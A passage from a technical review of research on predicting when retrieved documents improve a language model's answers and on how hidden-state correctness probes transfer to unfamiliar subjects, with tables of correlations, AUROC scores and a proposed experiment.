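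The ratio treats a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 the same as one from 0.4 to 0.8, although the second adds four times as much quality. This makes no difference if the documents are already available and using them carries no penalty, since the system then needs only the sign of the gain. If searches carry a penalty, a threshold on the log ratio works like Ding and colleagues' discount. A discount of 0.9 per search is equivalent to requiring a log ratio of at least −log 0.9, about 0.11.

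Tian and colleagues define gain as the F1 score of the answer with documents minus that of the closed-book answer. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses accuracy instead of F1 and measures the gain from a single passage, so a passage counts as useful only if it corrects an answer that a particular model gets wrong. Technion's *Predicting RAG Performance for Text Completion* describes an earlier version of the task, in which gain is how much retrieval lowers a model's perplexity as it continues a text.

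Dado and colleagues score quality in three ways: by the similarity of the two answers' embeddings, by a model that reads both answers together, and by an entailment model, which judges whether one answer follows from the other. Nearly all the embedding scores lie between 0.7 and 1, so gains on that measure stay between about −0.36 and 0.36.

On every dataset, the retrieved documents made many answers worse. The table shows the share of questions on which they lowered the embedding score. Each share is 100% minus the percentage of questions on which using the documents was the right choice, with ties counted as right.

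| Dataset | Falcon, BM25 | Falcon, E5 | Llama, BM25 | Llama, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48.6% | 36.0% | 53.4% | 36.6% |
| HotpotQA | 36.2% | 32.7% | 38.4% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 34.3% | 29.9% | 32.4% | 25.8% |

On HotpotQA, retrieval lowered quality for more than 30% of the questions with either model and either search method. Most of these losses are probably small. Any change in wording can move an embedding score, so a correct answer may score lower just because it is longer. With Falcon, BM25 passages lowered the score on nearly half of the Natural Questions set but raised the average from 0.786 to 0.796.

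### Two passes and two adapters

Internal Prober works in four steps:

1. Retrieve five passages for the question.
2. Run the language model over the question alone, and separately over the question with the passages. Each pass has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for this purpose.
3. From the hidden states of each pass, estimate the quality of the answer the model would give.
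4. Compare the two estimates. If the one with documents is higher, answer with the passages in the prompt, and otherwise answer without them.

LoRA, a common type of low-rank adapter, leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds a correction *BA*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. *B* and *A* are long, thin matrices with few entries. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction needs only 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

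The system must search for every question, because the second pass reads the passages. Internal Prober can still avoid writing an answer that the system won't use. Dado and colleagues calculate that it generates 82% to 95% fewer tokens than writing both answers in full before choosing. The model still has to write the chosen answer, so the saving over the whole process is smaller. Compared with always using the passages, Internal Prober saves no searches and adds computation, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the answers.

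Internal Prober's adapters change the hidden states as the model processes the text. As with P(IK), good predictions therefore don't show that the information was there before training. A probe on the same two passes without adapters would test whether it was. If the original model is to write the answer, it also has to process the chosen prompt again with the adapter switched off, because its hidden states will differ from those computed with the adapter.

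There is reason to expect useful information in the second pass. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared the hidden state of the last prompt token with and without a document. In chat models, a random document moved this state far. Relevant documents moved it relatively little, even for questions the model couldn't answer without them, and so did distracting documents, which are on topic but don't contain the answer. The size of the shift therefore helps identify useless documents but does not separate helpful ones from misleading ones, so a trained predictor has to find a more specific signal.

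The same experiments show that documents can prevent a correct answer without misleading the model, by causing it to decline the question. Yeh and Li took TriviaQA questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly without documents and added one distracting document to each. The chat version then answered only 8.5% correctly and declined to answer 61.8%, while the base version still answered 79.5% correctly. Much of the harm therefore came from the chat version's refusals, which a predictor might detect before the model writes them.

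### How closely predictions match actual gains

Dado and colleagues score each predictor by the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual gains, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. The table gives ranges across the two models, two search methods, three datasets and three quality measures.

| Predictor | What it uses | Correlation with actual gain |
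|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | Question and document collection | Mostly 0 to 0.1 |
| Text model without answers | Question and passages | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| Internal Prober | Hidden states from the two passes | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Token entropy | Both finished answers' probabilities | −0.04 to 0.56 |
| Text model with answers | Question, passages and both finished answers | 0.45 to 0.89 |

Word statistics, such as how rare the question's words are in the document collection, hardly predict the gain. Adding the passages improves the prediction a lot. The text models in the table are versions of ModernBERT, a network that processes text but doesn't generate it. Dado and colleagues trained them to output the gain. The version without answers has no access to the knowledge stored in Falcon or Llama, but it can detect whether the passages appear to answer the question.

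Internal Prober did significantly better than that version. Its advantage could come from information in the hidden states about what the model knows. But Falcon and Llama are many times larger than ModernBERT, so they may just be better at reading the passages. Using Llama's hidden states to predict Falcon's gains, and vice versa, would test this.

The entropy predictor compares the highest token entropy in the answers written with and without documents. It predicts a large gain if the model is much less uncertain with documents. It requires no training on gains, and its correlation averaged 0.44 when embeddings were used to measure the gain. When the measure was the model that reads both answers together, the average was only about 0.20, and the correlation was close to zero for Llama on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Internal Prober predicted gains better, without waiting for the model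 to write both answers in full.

The text model that reads both answers was the most accurate by a wide margin. Some of its advantage comes from cases where the two answers are identical, since the gain is then exactly zero and easy to predict. Its correlations on TriviaQA also depended on the quality measure, ranging from 0.87 to 0.89 for the embedding scores but from 0.55 to 0.74 for the other two, so it probably learned some patterns specific to the embedding measure as well as what makes an answer correct.

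Internal Prober can recover much of the difference by letting the model begin both answers. Dado and colleagues tested this for Falcon on TriviaQA with BM25. The correlation rose most over the first few tokens and levelled off at about eight, close to the correlation the text model reached with both full answers. Trivia answers are short, so eight tokens may contain most of one. The first eight tokens of a longer answer could easily be introductory words that contain little useful information.

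Internal Prober's correlations account for only 12% to 37% of the variation in gains. Tian and colleagues had even weaker results with simpler predictors. For Natural Questions, they used a linear regression that combined search scores, passage readability, and the model's perplexity on the passages and on its answer. With E5 passages, the regression's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with answer quality but only 0.25 with the gain.

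The gain from retrieval is harder to predict than answer quality because a question's difficulty affects the answers both with and without documents. Suppose an easy question scores 0.90 without documents and 0.95 with them, and a hard one scores 0.10 and 0.15. A predictor that recognises only difficulty would correctly rank the two answers that use documents, but both questions gain 0.05. The shortcuts in question wording that help a probe predict errors are therefore much less useful for predicting gain.

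Some of what remains seems to be fairly simple information about what the search found. *Return or Revise?* (2026) describes a trained policy that decides whether to keep a draft answer or revise it using five retrieved passages. Giving the policy only the passages' titles lowered accuracy by 0.41 to 0.89 points. Two training runs of the unchanged policy differed by up to 0.43 points, so the full text made only a modest difference beyond the titles. Titles often show whether the search found a page on the right subject.

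### Choosing which answer to give

A correlation does not show how much a system gains from acting on the predictions. Dado and colleagues therefore used the documents only when the predicted gain was above zero, and compared this with always using them and with a perfect selector, which always picks the better of the two answers. They report how much of the distance between those two policies each predictor closed:

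share closed = (selector − always) / (perfect − always).

With Llama and BM25 on Natural Questions, always using the documents gave an average embedding score of 0.803, Internal Prober gave 0.819, and the perfect selector gave 0.830. Internal Prober therefore closed 59% (0.016/0.027) of the gap between always using the documents and perfect selection. The table gives Internal Prober's results for the embedding measure.

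| Dataset | Falcon, BM25 | Llama, BM25 | Falcon, E5 | Llama, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 41% | 59% | 17% | 14% |
| HotpotQA | 19% | 29% | 0% | 17% |
| TriviaQA | 32% | 44% | 18% | 20% |

Across all three quality measures, the share ranged from about 4% to 60% with BM25 and averaged 32%. With E5, it ranged from −4% to 33% and averaged 12%. A negative share means that always using the documents would have been better. The share is imprecise when the distance is short. For Falcon with E5 on Natural Questions, the distance is 0.012, so a change of 0.001 in the average score changes the share by 8 percentage points.

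The 60% figure also makes Internal Prober look better than it was. It comes from Llama with BM25 on Natural Questions, scored by entailment, where always using the documents scored 0.329 and never using them scored 0.439. The 60% is measured from the lower of these scores. Internal Prober reached 0.455, which is only 16% of the way from never using the documents to the perfect selector's 0.538. Llama's entailment result on TriviaQA with BM25 has the same problem, and its share falls from 53% to 32% when measured from never using the documents. In the other 16 conditions with BM25, always using the documents was the better of the two fixed policies, so the comparison is fair.

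Each of these selectors was evaluated on the measure it was trained to predict. As a check, Dado and colleagues also had a language model grade the chosen answers for Falcon with BM25. The table shows the average grades for selectors trained on embedding scores.

| Dataset | Never use documents | Always use documents | Internal Prober | Text model with both answers | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
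| Natural Questions | 0.380 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.492 | 0.558 |
| HotpotQA | 0.317 | 0.525 | 0.530 | 0.513 | 0.587 |
| TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.821 |

Internal Prober outperformed the text model on all three datasets, although the text model had predicted the embedding gains much more accurately. It also did better in five of the six comparisons where the selectors had learned from the other two measures. Dado and colleagues suggest that Internal Prober is more robust because it learns to predict all three measures at once, while each text model learns only one. These results are encouraging for probing hidden states, but they also mean that the text model's high correlations are a poor guide to which selector gives better answers. The improvement is modest. On HotpotQA, Internal Prober raised the average grade by only 0.005 over always using the documents.

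### Why better search leaves less to decide

A selector can only improve on a fixed policy if that policy sometimes makes the wrong choice. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) expresses the room for improvement as the smaller of two rates, and a short derivation shows why. Let *a* be the model's closed-book accuracy, *ρ*₊ the share of all questions on which documents turn a wrong answer into a right one, and *ρ*₋ the share on which they do the opposite. Then the accuracy of each policy is:

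- never using documents: *a*
- always using documents: *a* + *ρ*₊ − *ρ*₋
- choosing perfectly: *a* + *ρ*₊

Choosing perfectly when to use documents improves on the better fixed policy by min(*ρ*₊, *ρ*₋). If documents help more often than they harm, the better fixed policy is to always use them, and perfect choices add *ρ*₋. If they harm more often, the better policy is never to use them, and perfect choices add *ρ*₊.

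In Mallen and colleagues' test with GPT-3, retrieval corrected 17% of the answers (*ρ*₊) and spoiled 10% (*ρ*₋). Always retrieving therefore added 7 points, and a perfect selector could have added another 10. If a better search engine corrected 25% and spoiled 5%, always retrieving would add 20 points and a perfect selector only 5 more.

The results for BM25 and E5 follow this pattern. The perfect selector's lead over always using the documents was smaller with E5 than with BM25 in all 18 comparisons (two models, three datasets and three quality measures). On average, the lead was smaller by between a quarter and a third, depending on the measure.

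That explains why there was less to gain, but Internal Prober also captured a smaller share of what remained. One likely reason is that a better search engine makes mistakes that are harder to recognise. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly an irrelevant passage misleads a model. They told the model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer, and calculated

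distracting effect = 1 − *p*("NO-RESPONSE").

A passage that leaves the model only 20% likely to decline to answer has a distracting effect of 0.8. For a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, a typical distractor would be a passage giving his son Robert's. Irrelevant passages were more distracting when they came from stronger search systems and when they ranked nearer the top. Re-ranking the results with a second model made the irrelevant passages in the top positions even more distracting. This makes sense, because a passage has to look like an answer for a good search engine to return it, and the same resemblance can mislead the language model.

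Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten results for more than 60% of questions. Internal Prober reads the passages with the same language model that they may mislead, but training on actual gains should teach it to discount some of them. Many of the bad passages that BM25 retrieves merely share words with the question, and these should be easier to reject.

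A developer choosing between the two improvements should probably start with the search engine. Always using E5 passages gave better average quality than Internal Prober with BM25 passages in 17 of the 18 comparisons. On Natural Questions, by the embedding measure, it also did slightly better than perfect selection with BM25 passages, scoring 0.816 against 0.813 for Falcon and 0.833 against 0.830 for Llama. A selector can't make up for a page that the search engine didn't find. Selection is more useful when the developer can't replace the search engine, or when the documents cover the users' questions unevenly.

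### Deciding whether to search again

Internal Prober cannot help a system skip the search it depends on, but a prediction made after one search could let the system skip the next. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied this for systems that search repeatedly while reasoning about multi-hop questions. After each search, they made the model stop and give its best answer so far. They measured that answer's F1 score and defined the search's gain as the change in F1 from the previous answer. If the scores after successive searches are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the second search has a gain of 0.7 and the third a gain of zero.

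In most runs, only one search changed the score substantially, and many later searches added nothing measurable. Predictors that used the questions, passages and reasoning, but not hidden states, again predicted the quality of the current answer better than they predicted the gain from a search. The best correlations for quality were above 0.43. Stopping early based on these predictions cut the number of search rounds by about 11% and kept about 98% of the final answer quality. The saving is small given how many later searches were unnecessary, and some quality is lost, so stopping early is worthwhile mainly where each round is slow or expensive.

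## How probes perform on unfamiliar subjects

Users of a search tool will ask about subjects that the probe's training questions did not cover. A direction learned from trivia carries over to other simple facts and to plain arithmetic, but real questions also differ in source, wording and length. Several experiments measure how much accuracy a probe loses under such changes. All of them find some loss, but the proposed explanations differ.

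### Questions with and without a passage

*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* tests linear probes on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. The probes read the last prompt token's hidden state at layer 17, a vector of 2,560 numbers, and predict whether the model's answer will be wrong. The questions come from 14 collections in two groups.

| | Medical | Reading comprehension |
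|---|---|---|
| Collections | 9 | 5 |
| Questions in each | about 650 | 647 |
| Prompt | Question only | Question and a source passage |
| Grading | Another language model compares the answer with a reference | Word overlap with the reference |
| Share of test answers that are wrong | 6% to 72% | 8% to 55% |

The medical group draws on sources ranging from US government health pages and licensing exams to patients' posts on internet forums. These questions test what Gemma can answer from its weights, so the results are directly relevant to deciding whether to search. In the reading-comprehension group, Gemma is instructed to use only the passage, and an error usually means that it misread the text. Those results are more relevant after a search, when a system checks whether the model can answer from the retrieved text.

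The researchers first trained a probe on one collection and tested it on each of the others in the same group. In medicine, the average AUROC fell from 0.624 on a probe's own collection to 0.558 on another. In reading comprehension, it fell from 0.759 to 0.709. Since guessing scores 0.5, the medical probes lost more than half of their small lead over chance, and the reading-comprehension probes about a fifth. Results varied widely between pairs of collections. A probe trained on the government health pages scored 0.808 on questions from African clinicians and exams, while one trained on American exam questions scored 0.378 on online consultations, well below chance.

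Some of this variation is noise. Three of the medical collections had only eight to ten wrong answers among 130 test questions, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1. A 7-billion-parameter model, rather than a clinician, graded the answers, so some of the medical labels are probably wrong.

Training on several collections helped. When probes were trained on all but one collection in a group, their AUROC on the omitted collection averaged 0.627 in medicine and 0.763 in reading comprehension. Probes trained on the target collection itself did about as well (0.637 and 0.759). However, the pooled medical probe had about eight times as many training questions as the probe it matched, so the comparison doesn't show that changing the source doesn't lower performance.

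### Why random dimensions worked

The researchers then trained probes on only 250 of the 2,560 numbers. To choose which ones, they computed an F statistic for each number, which compares the gap between its averages for right and wrong answers with how much it varies within each group. One filter kept the numbers with the highest F over all the training collections pooled. Another favoured numbers whose F was high and similar across collections. The table gives the average AUROC on the collection left out.

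| Input to the probe | Medical | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,560 numbers | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| 250 with the highest pooled F | 0.657 | 0.807 |
| 250 with a high and stable F | 0.689 | 0.780 |
| 250 at random, average of ten draws | 0.677 | 0.788 |
| All 2,560, with training stopped early | 0.691 | 0.795 |
| 16,384 SAE features | 0.635 | 0.721 |
| Words of the prompt (TF-IDF) | 0.583 | 0.543 |

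The fourth row suggests that the filters did not isolate the dimensions that encode whether Gemma can answer from memory. Random choices produced about four-fifths of the best filter's gain in medicine and more than half of it in reading comprehension. If 250 special numbers held the signal, a random draw of 250 would include only about 24 of them (250 × 250/2,560) and should do much worse than the full hidden state, but it did better. Each filter also did worse than random choice in one of the two groups.

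Overfitting is a simpler explanation for the pattern. The signal is spread over many numbers, so a tenth of them still carry much of it. A probe with a tenth of the weights is less able to fit peculiarities of its training collections, such as topics or question styles that happened to go with errors there. The fifth row supports this explanation because stopping training early, which also limits overfitting, gave as large a gain in medicine without removing any numbers.

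The filters may still help a little. In reading comprehension, the pooled filter clearly beat random choice on average precision (0.642 against 0.599), which depends more on the questions ranked most likely to be wrong. On AUROC, the best filter beat random choice by 0.012 in medicine and 0.018 in reading comprehension, but both differences could be due to chance.

In medicine, only 10.7% of the numbers with a high and stable F were either higher for wrong answers in all eight training collections or lower in all eight. The rest changed direction between collections. Choosing numbers for a consistent direction raised the share to 58%, but the AUROC was 0.677, the same as with randomly chosen numbers.

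The random-subset control is evidence against special dimensions, but it doesn't rule out a special direction spread across all 2,560 dimensions.

Adapting the probe to the new collection helped little. Adding 50 labelled questions from the target raised the medical average only from 0.619 to 0.641. The researchers also adjusted the training hidden states to match the variances and correlations of about 97 unlabelled target questions. With the pooled filter, this raised the medical average from 0.657 to 0.691, but about nine-tenths of the gain came from one forum collection with eight wrong answers. In reading comprehension, the same adjustment lowered the average from 0.807 to 0.793.

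No method transferred between the two groups. Probes trained on all the medical collections averaged 0.500 on reading comprehension, and probes trained on reading comprehension averaged 0.489 on the medical collections. The two groups differ in subject, grading and whether the prompt includes a passage, so the cause is unclear. Still, a system that uses one probe before and after a search should train it on prompts with and without passages, as Probing-RAG does with its drafts.

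### Transfer between different tasks

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had earlier compared transferred probes with token probabilities on a wider range of tasks. Their ten datasets included trivia, mathematics, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and working out which person a pronoun refers to. They used versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and probed mainly the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral's chat version on TriviaQA, probing the answer tokens gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for probing the end of the question.

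Most of the probes scored above 0.5 on datasets they had not been trained on. This is weak evidence for a general signal, because Orgad and colleagues found that the probes did little better than a simple baseline, the lowest score the model gave to any token of its answer. The probes beat the baseline mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts for TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles.

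Even this comparison overstated the probes' performance, because it counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7. A system can't detect that it should reverse the ranking on a new subject. However, the baseline needs a finished answer, so a system that must decide as soon as it has read the question can't use it.

Later work with newer models confirmed the failures and looked for their cause in the geometry of the probes. For *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets. The probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions but poorly between those sets and biology or mathematics. The directions the probes learned were also more similar where transfer was good. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the cosine similarity between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions directions was above 0.7, while for most other pairs it was below 0.5.

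Azizian and colleagues then tried to build the direction for each task out of the directions for the other six:

*w* = *α*₁*w*₁ + *α*₂*w*₂ + … + *α*₆*w*₆.

The method sets the six weights *α* using labelled questions from the target task, but it cannot learn a new direction. It did worse than a probe trained on the target task without this restriction, so the other directions all lacked something that separates right from wrong answers on that task.

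Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, dispute the conclusion that each task has its own direction. They object that an ordinary cosine is misleading when hidden states hardly vary along most dimensions, since a difference between two probes along those dimensions barely changes their scores. Their alternative weights each dimension by how much the data vary:

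similarity = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √((*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁)(*w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂)),

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. Take the directions (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) from the earlier example, whose cosine is 0.1. If the three numbers vary independently, with a variance of 100 for the first and 1 for the others, the similarity is 100/109, or about 0.92. The two probes would rank questions almost identically. Across pairs of datasets in Llama 3.3 70B, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

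In the same model, probes trained on one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to the other four but failed on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each, and Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even where transfer between two datasets fails.

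One direction can work on several tasks even if the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose right answers raise the first number of the hidden state on one task and the second number on another, and in each case the other number stays constant. The direction (1, 1) then works on both tasks. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks. To show that a shared direction is useful on new subjects, researchers have to test it on a subject left out of training. When Azizian and colleagues did this, the probes did substantially worse than probes trained on that subject.

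The two experiments also measured different things. Ying and colleagues tested whether probes could detect false statements among five kinds of prepared text, while Azizian and colleagues tested whether probes could detect the model's own mistakes. Detecting the model's mistakes is closer to deciding when to search, though Azizian and colleagues' probes used the hidden state at the end of the answer rather than at the end of the question.

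### Predicting semantic entropy instead of correctness

Another approach is to train the probe on a different target. A correctness label depends on the reference answer as well as the model, and some references are incomplete or wrong. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, therefore trained probes to predict semantic entropy, the measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. They made the labels as follows:

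1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if an entailment model judges that each follows from the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers.
4. Label each question "high" or "low", with the cut-off placed so that the entropies on each side of it vary as little as possible.

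If six of ten answers name Paris, three name Lyon and one names Nice, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It is 0 if all ten agree and about 2.30 if all ten differ. A linear probe then learns to predict the label from one hidden state, so the system needs no extra samples after training.

Semantic entropy probes and ordinary correctness probes detected wrong answers about equally well on the datasets used for training, but the semantic entropy probes did better on a dataset left out of training. The table shows their average advantage in AUROC.

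| Model | Answer length | Lead over correctness probes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Short | 0.105 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 0.099 |
| Llama 2 7B | Short | 0.077 |
| Llama 2 70B | Short | 0.079 |
| Llama 2 70B | Full sentence | 0.022 |
| Llama 3 70B | Full sentence | 0.062 |

Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from a model's hidden states because it is a property of the model, while a correctness probe may rely on features of its training set, such as a field in which the model does badly. Both explanations are plausible, but overfitting may also have contributed. They trained both kinds of probe with the software's default penalty on large weights. In the Gemma-3 experiments, medical probes with that penalty averaged about 0.58 on a new collection, and probes with a penalty a hundred times stronger averaged about 0.62. If correctness labels are noisier than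 uncertainty labels, a weak penalty would hurt correctness probes more. Repeating the comparison with a well-chosen penalty for each kind of probe would show whether overfitting contributed.

Even if a probe transfers poorly to new subjects, a company running a search system could retrain it on its own users' questions without anyone grading the answers, because none of the four steps uses a correct answer. Semantic entropy can also fall when the model is given a relevant document. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to TriviaQA prompts, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although no training prompt had included a passage.

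Most of these results come from probes that read the end of a finished answer. Probes on the last token of the question predicted semantic entropy almost as well, but the comparison of how well probes transferred to unfamiliar subjects used finished answers. Even a perfect prediction of semantic entropy would miss errors that a model repeats in every sample.

### Features for answerability

If an SAE separates a model's concepts cleanly, one of its features might work on new subjects where a probe trained on a single dataset fails. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* for answerability, which is whether the available information is enough to answer a question. They used Gemma 2 with SAEs of about 131,000 features, and selected the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in a version of SQuAD, where each question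 comes with a passage that may or may not contain the answer.

On SQuAD, the best features classified about 80% of the questions correctly, and a linear probe about 90%. Neither was reliable on other datasets. Both did well on equations that were solvable or had an unknown variable, and some features matched the probe on another set of passages, but most features did badly on yes-or-no questions.

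The dataset most relevant to closed-book knowledge tested whether the model knew the age of a person described as a great actor. Only some of the people were celebrities, and the text never gave their ages. The linear probe did badly, although a few SAE features did fairly well. The probe's poor result isn't surprising, because it was trained to detect whether a passage contains an answer, not whether the model recognises a name.

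In an earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues also found features that worked on the celebrity questions, the equations and the yes-or-no questions, but these were not the features that did best on SQuAD. A developer would need labelled questions from the new subject to find them, and some of the 131,000 candidates may look good by luck. Combining several features improved the results on SQuAD but not elsewhere. Similarly, in the Gemma-3 results in the table above, replacing the hidden state with SAE features brought no reliable gain in either group.

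### Topic, direction or threshold

The simplest explanation for failed transfer is that probes partly learn which topics and kinds of question the model gets wrong, which is no help when the topics change. Seo and colleagues provide direct evidence by comparing probes with a tiny text encoder that reads the question. On a dataset that asks for long explanations, the probe's AUROC with Llama 3 8B was 0.847 and the encoder's was 0.694. When the training and test questions came from different fields, the scores fell to 0.686 and 0.619. The probe's lead shrank from 0.153 to 0.067, whereas on simple facts it had doubled. This suggests that on long answers, much of the probe's advantage over the encoder was also specific to the field.

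Topic cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the Gemma-3 experiments, the words of the prompt predicted errors on a new reading-comprehension dataset hardly better than chance, while the probes scored between 0.76 and 0.81. The evidence in medicine is less clear. The probe on the full hidden state scored only 0.045 higher than the words, a difference that could be due to chance, and only the probes with less overfitting did clearly better than the words.

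In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested each of these shifts separately. They put a medical exam question and a proposed answer in the prompt, asked the model whether the answer was correct, and probed the last token. They used four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including Gemma-3-4B. The probes' average AUROC was 0.775 on familiar material, and the table shows how far it fell under the shifts.

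| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style, such as clinical notes or slang | 0.10 |
| Exam collection, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Exam collection, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Every question appeared in training once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so topic did not predict whether an answer was right, and the probe could not have learned it as a shortcut. The small effect of specialty therefore cannot refute the topic explanation. A probe that predicts the model's own errors from the question alone could still learn to rely on topic.

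The large drop in AUROC on MedMCQA has a different cause. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of its questions in the style of the training exam, and the AUROC stayed at 0.56. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how the dataset's wrong answer options were written. Those options could not affect a probe that reads only an open question, so the 0.21 drop is a poor estimate of how much a retrieval probe would lose.

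The idea that each domain has its own direction fits the near-chance transfer between medical questions and reading comprehension, and the failure of Azizian and colleagues' combinations. It fits transfer among factual datasets less well, and how well it fits may also depend on the model. Kazei trained correctness probes on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. The Llama model's probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label, while the Gemma and Qwen models' probes did worse than that guess on average. The layer matters too. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements in layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements in almost exactly the wrong order, but probes in the middle layers did not. A researcher who picks a layer by its score on the training task can therefore miss one that transfers.

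A shifted threshold cannot explain a fall in AUROC within one collection, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The shift is still a serious problem. For one of Mishra and colleagues' models, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. Kazei's results may include the same effect, since they measure accuracy at a fixed threshold. When a system receives questions on many subjects at once, a shift in one subject's scores can also distort the overall ranking. If all scores for law questions are 0.3 too high, the system will retrieve documents for easy law questions before hard medical ones, even if it ranks the questions within each subject perfectly.

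### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could distinguish these causes from one another and from the overfitting that the random subsets revealed. Researchers would collect closed-book questions on many subjects, grade the model's answers, and select training questions so that the model answered half of them correctly within each topic and question type. They would train a probe on these questions, test it on a subject left out of training, and compare it with a probe trained on the same number of questions from that subject. A text encoder trained on the same labels would show whether the balancing had removed the shortcuts.

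| Cause of failed transfer | AUROC on the new subject after balancing | What would restore performance |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and question style | Close to that of the probe trained on the subject | Balanced training questions |
| A separate direction for each domain | Well below it, however varied the training set | Labelled questions from the new subject |
| Overfitting | Below it at first, but close with a stronger penalty | A stronger penalty or more training questions |
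| Threshold only | Close to it even without balancing | A new threshold |

The causes can occur together, so it would be useful to measure how much of the lost performance each remedy recovers. Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Mishra and colleagues balanced their labels but put a proposed answer in the prompt. The Gemma-3 researchers used open medical questions but did not balance right and wrong answers within topics.
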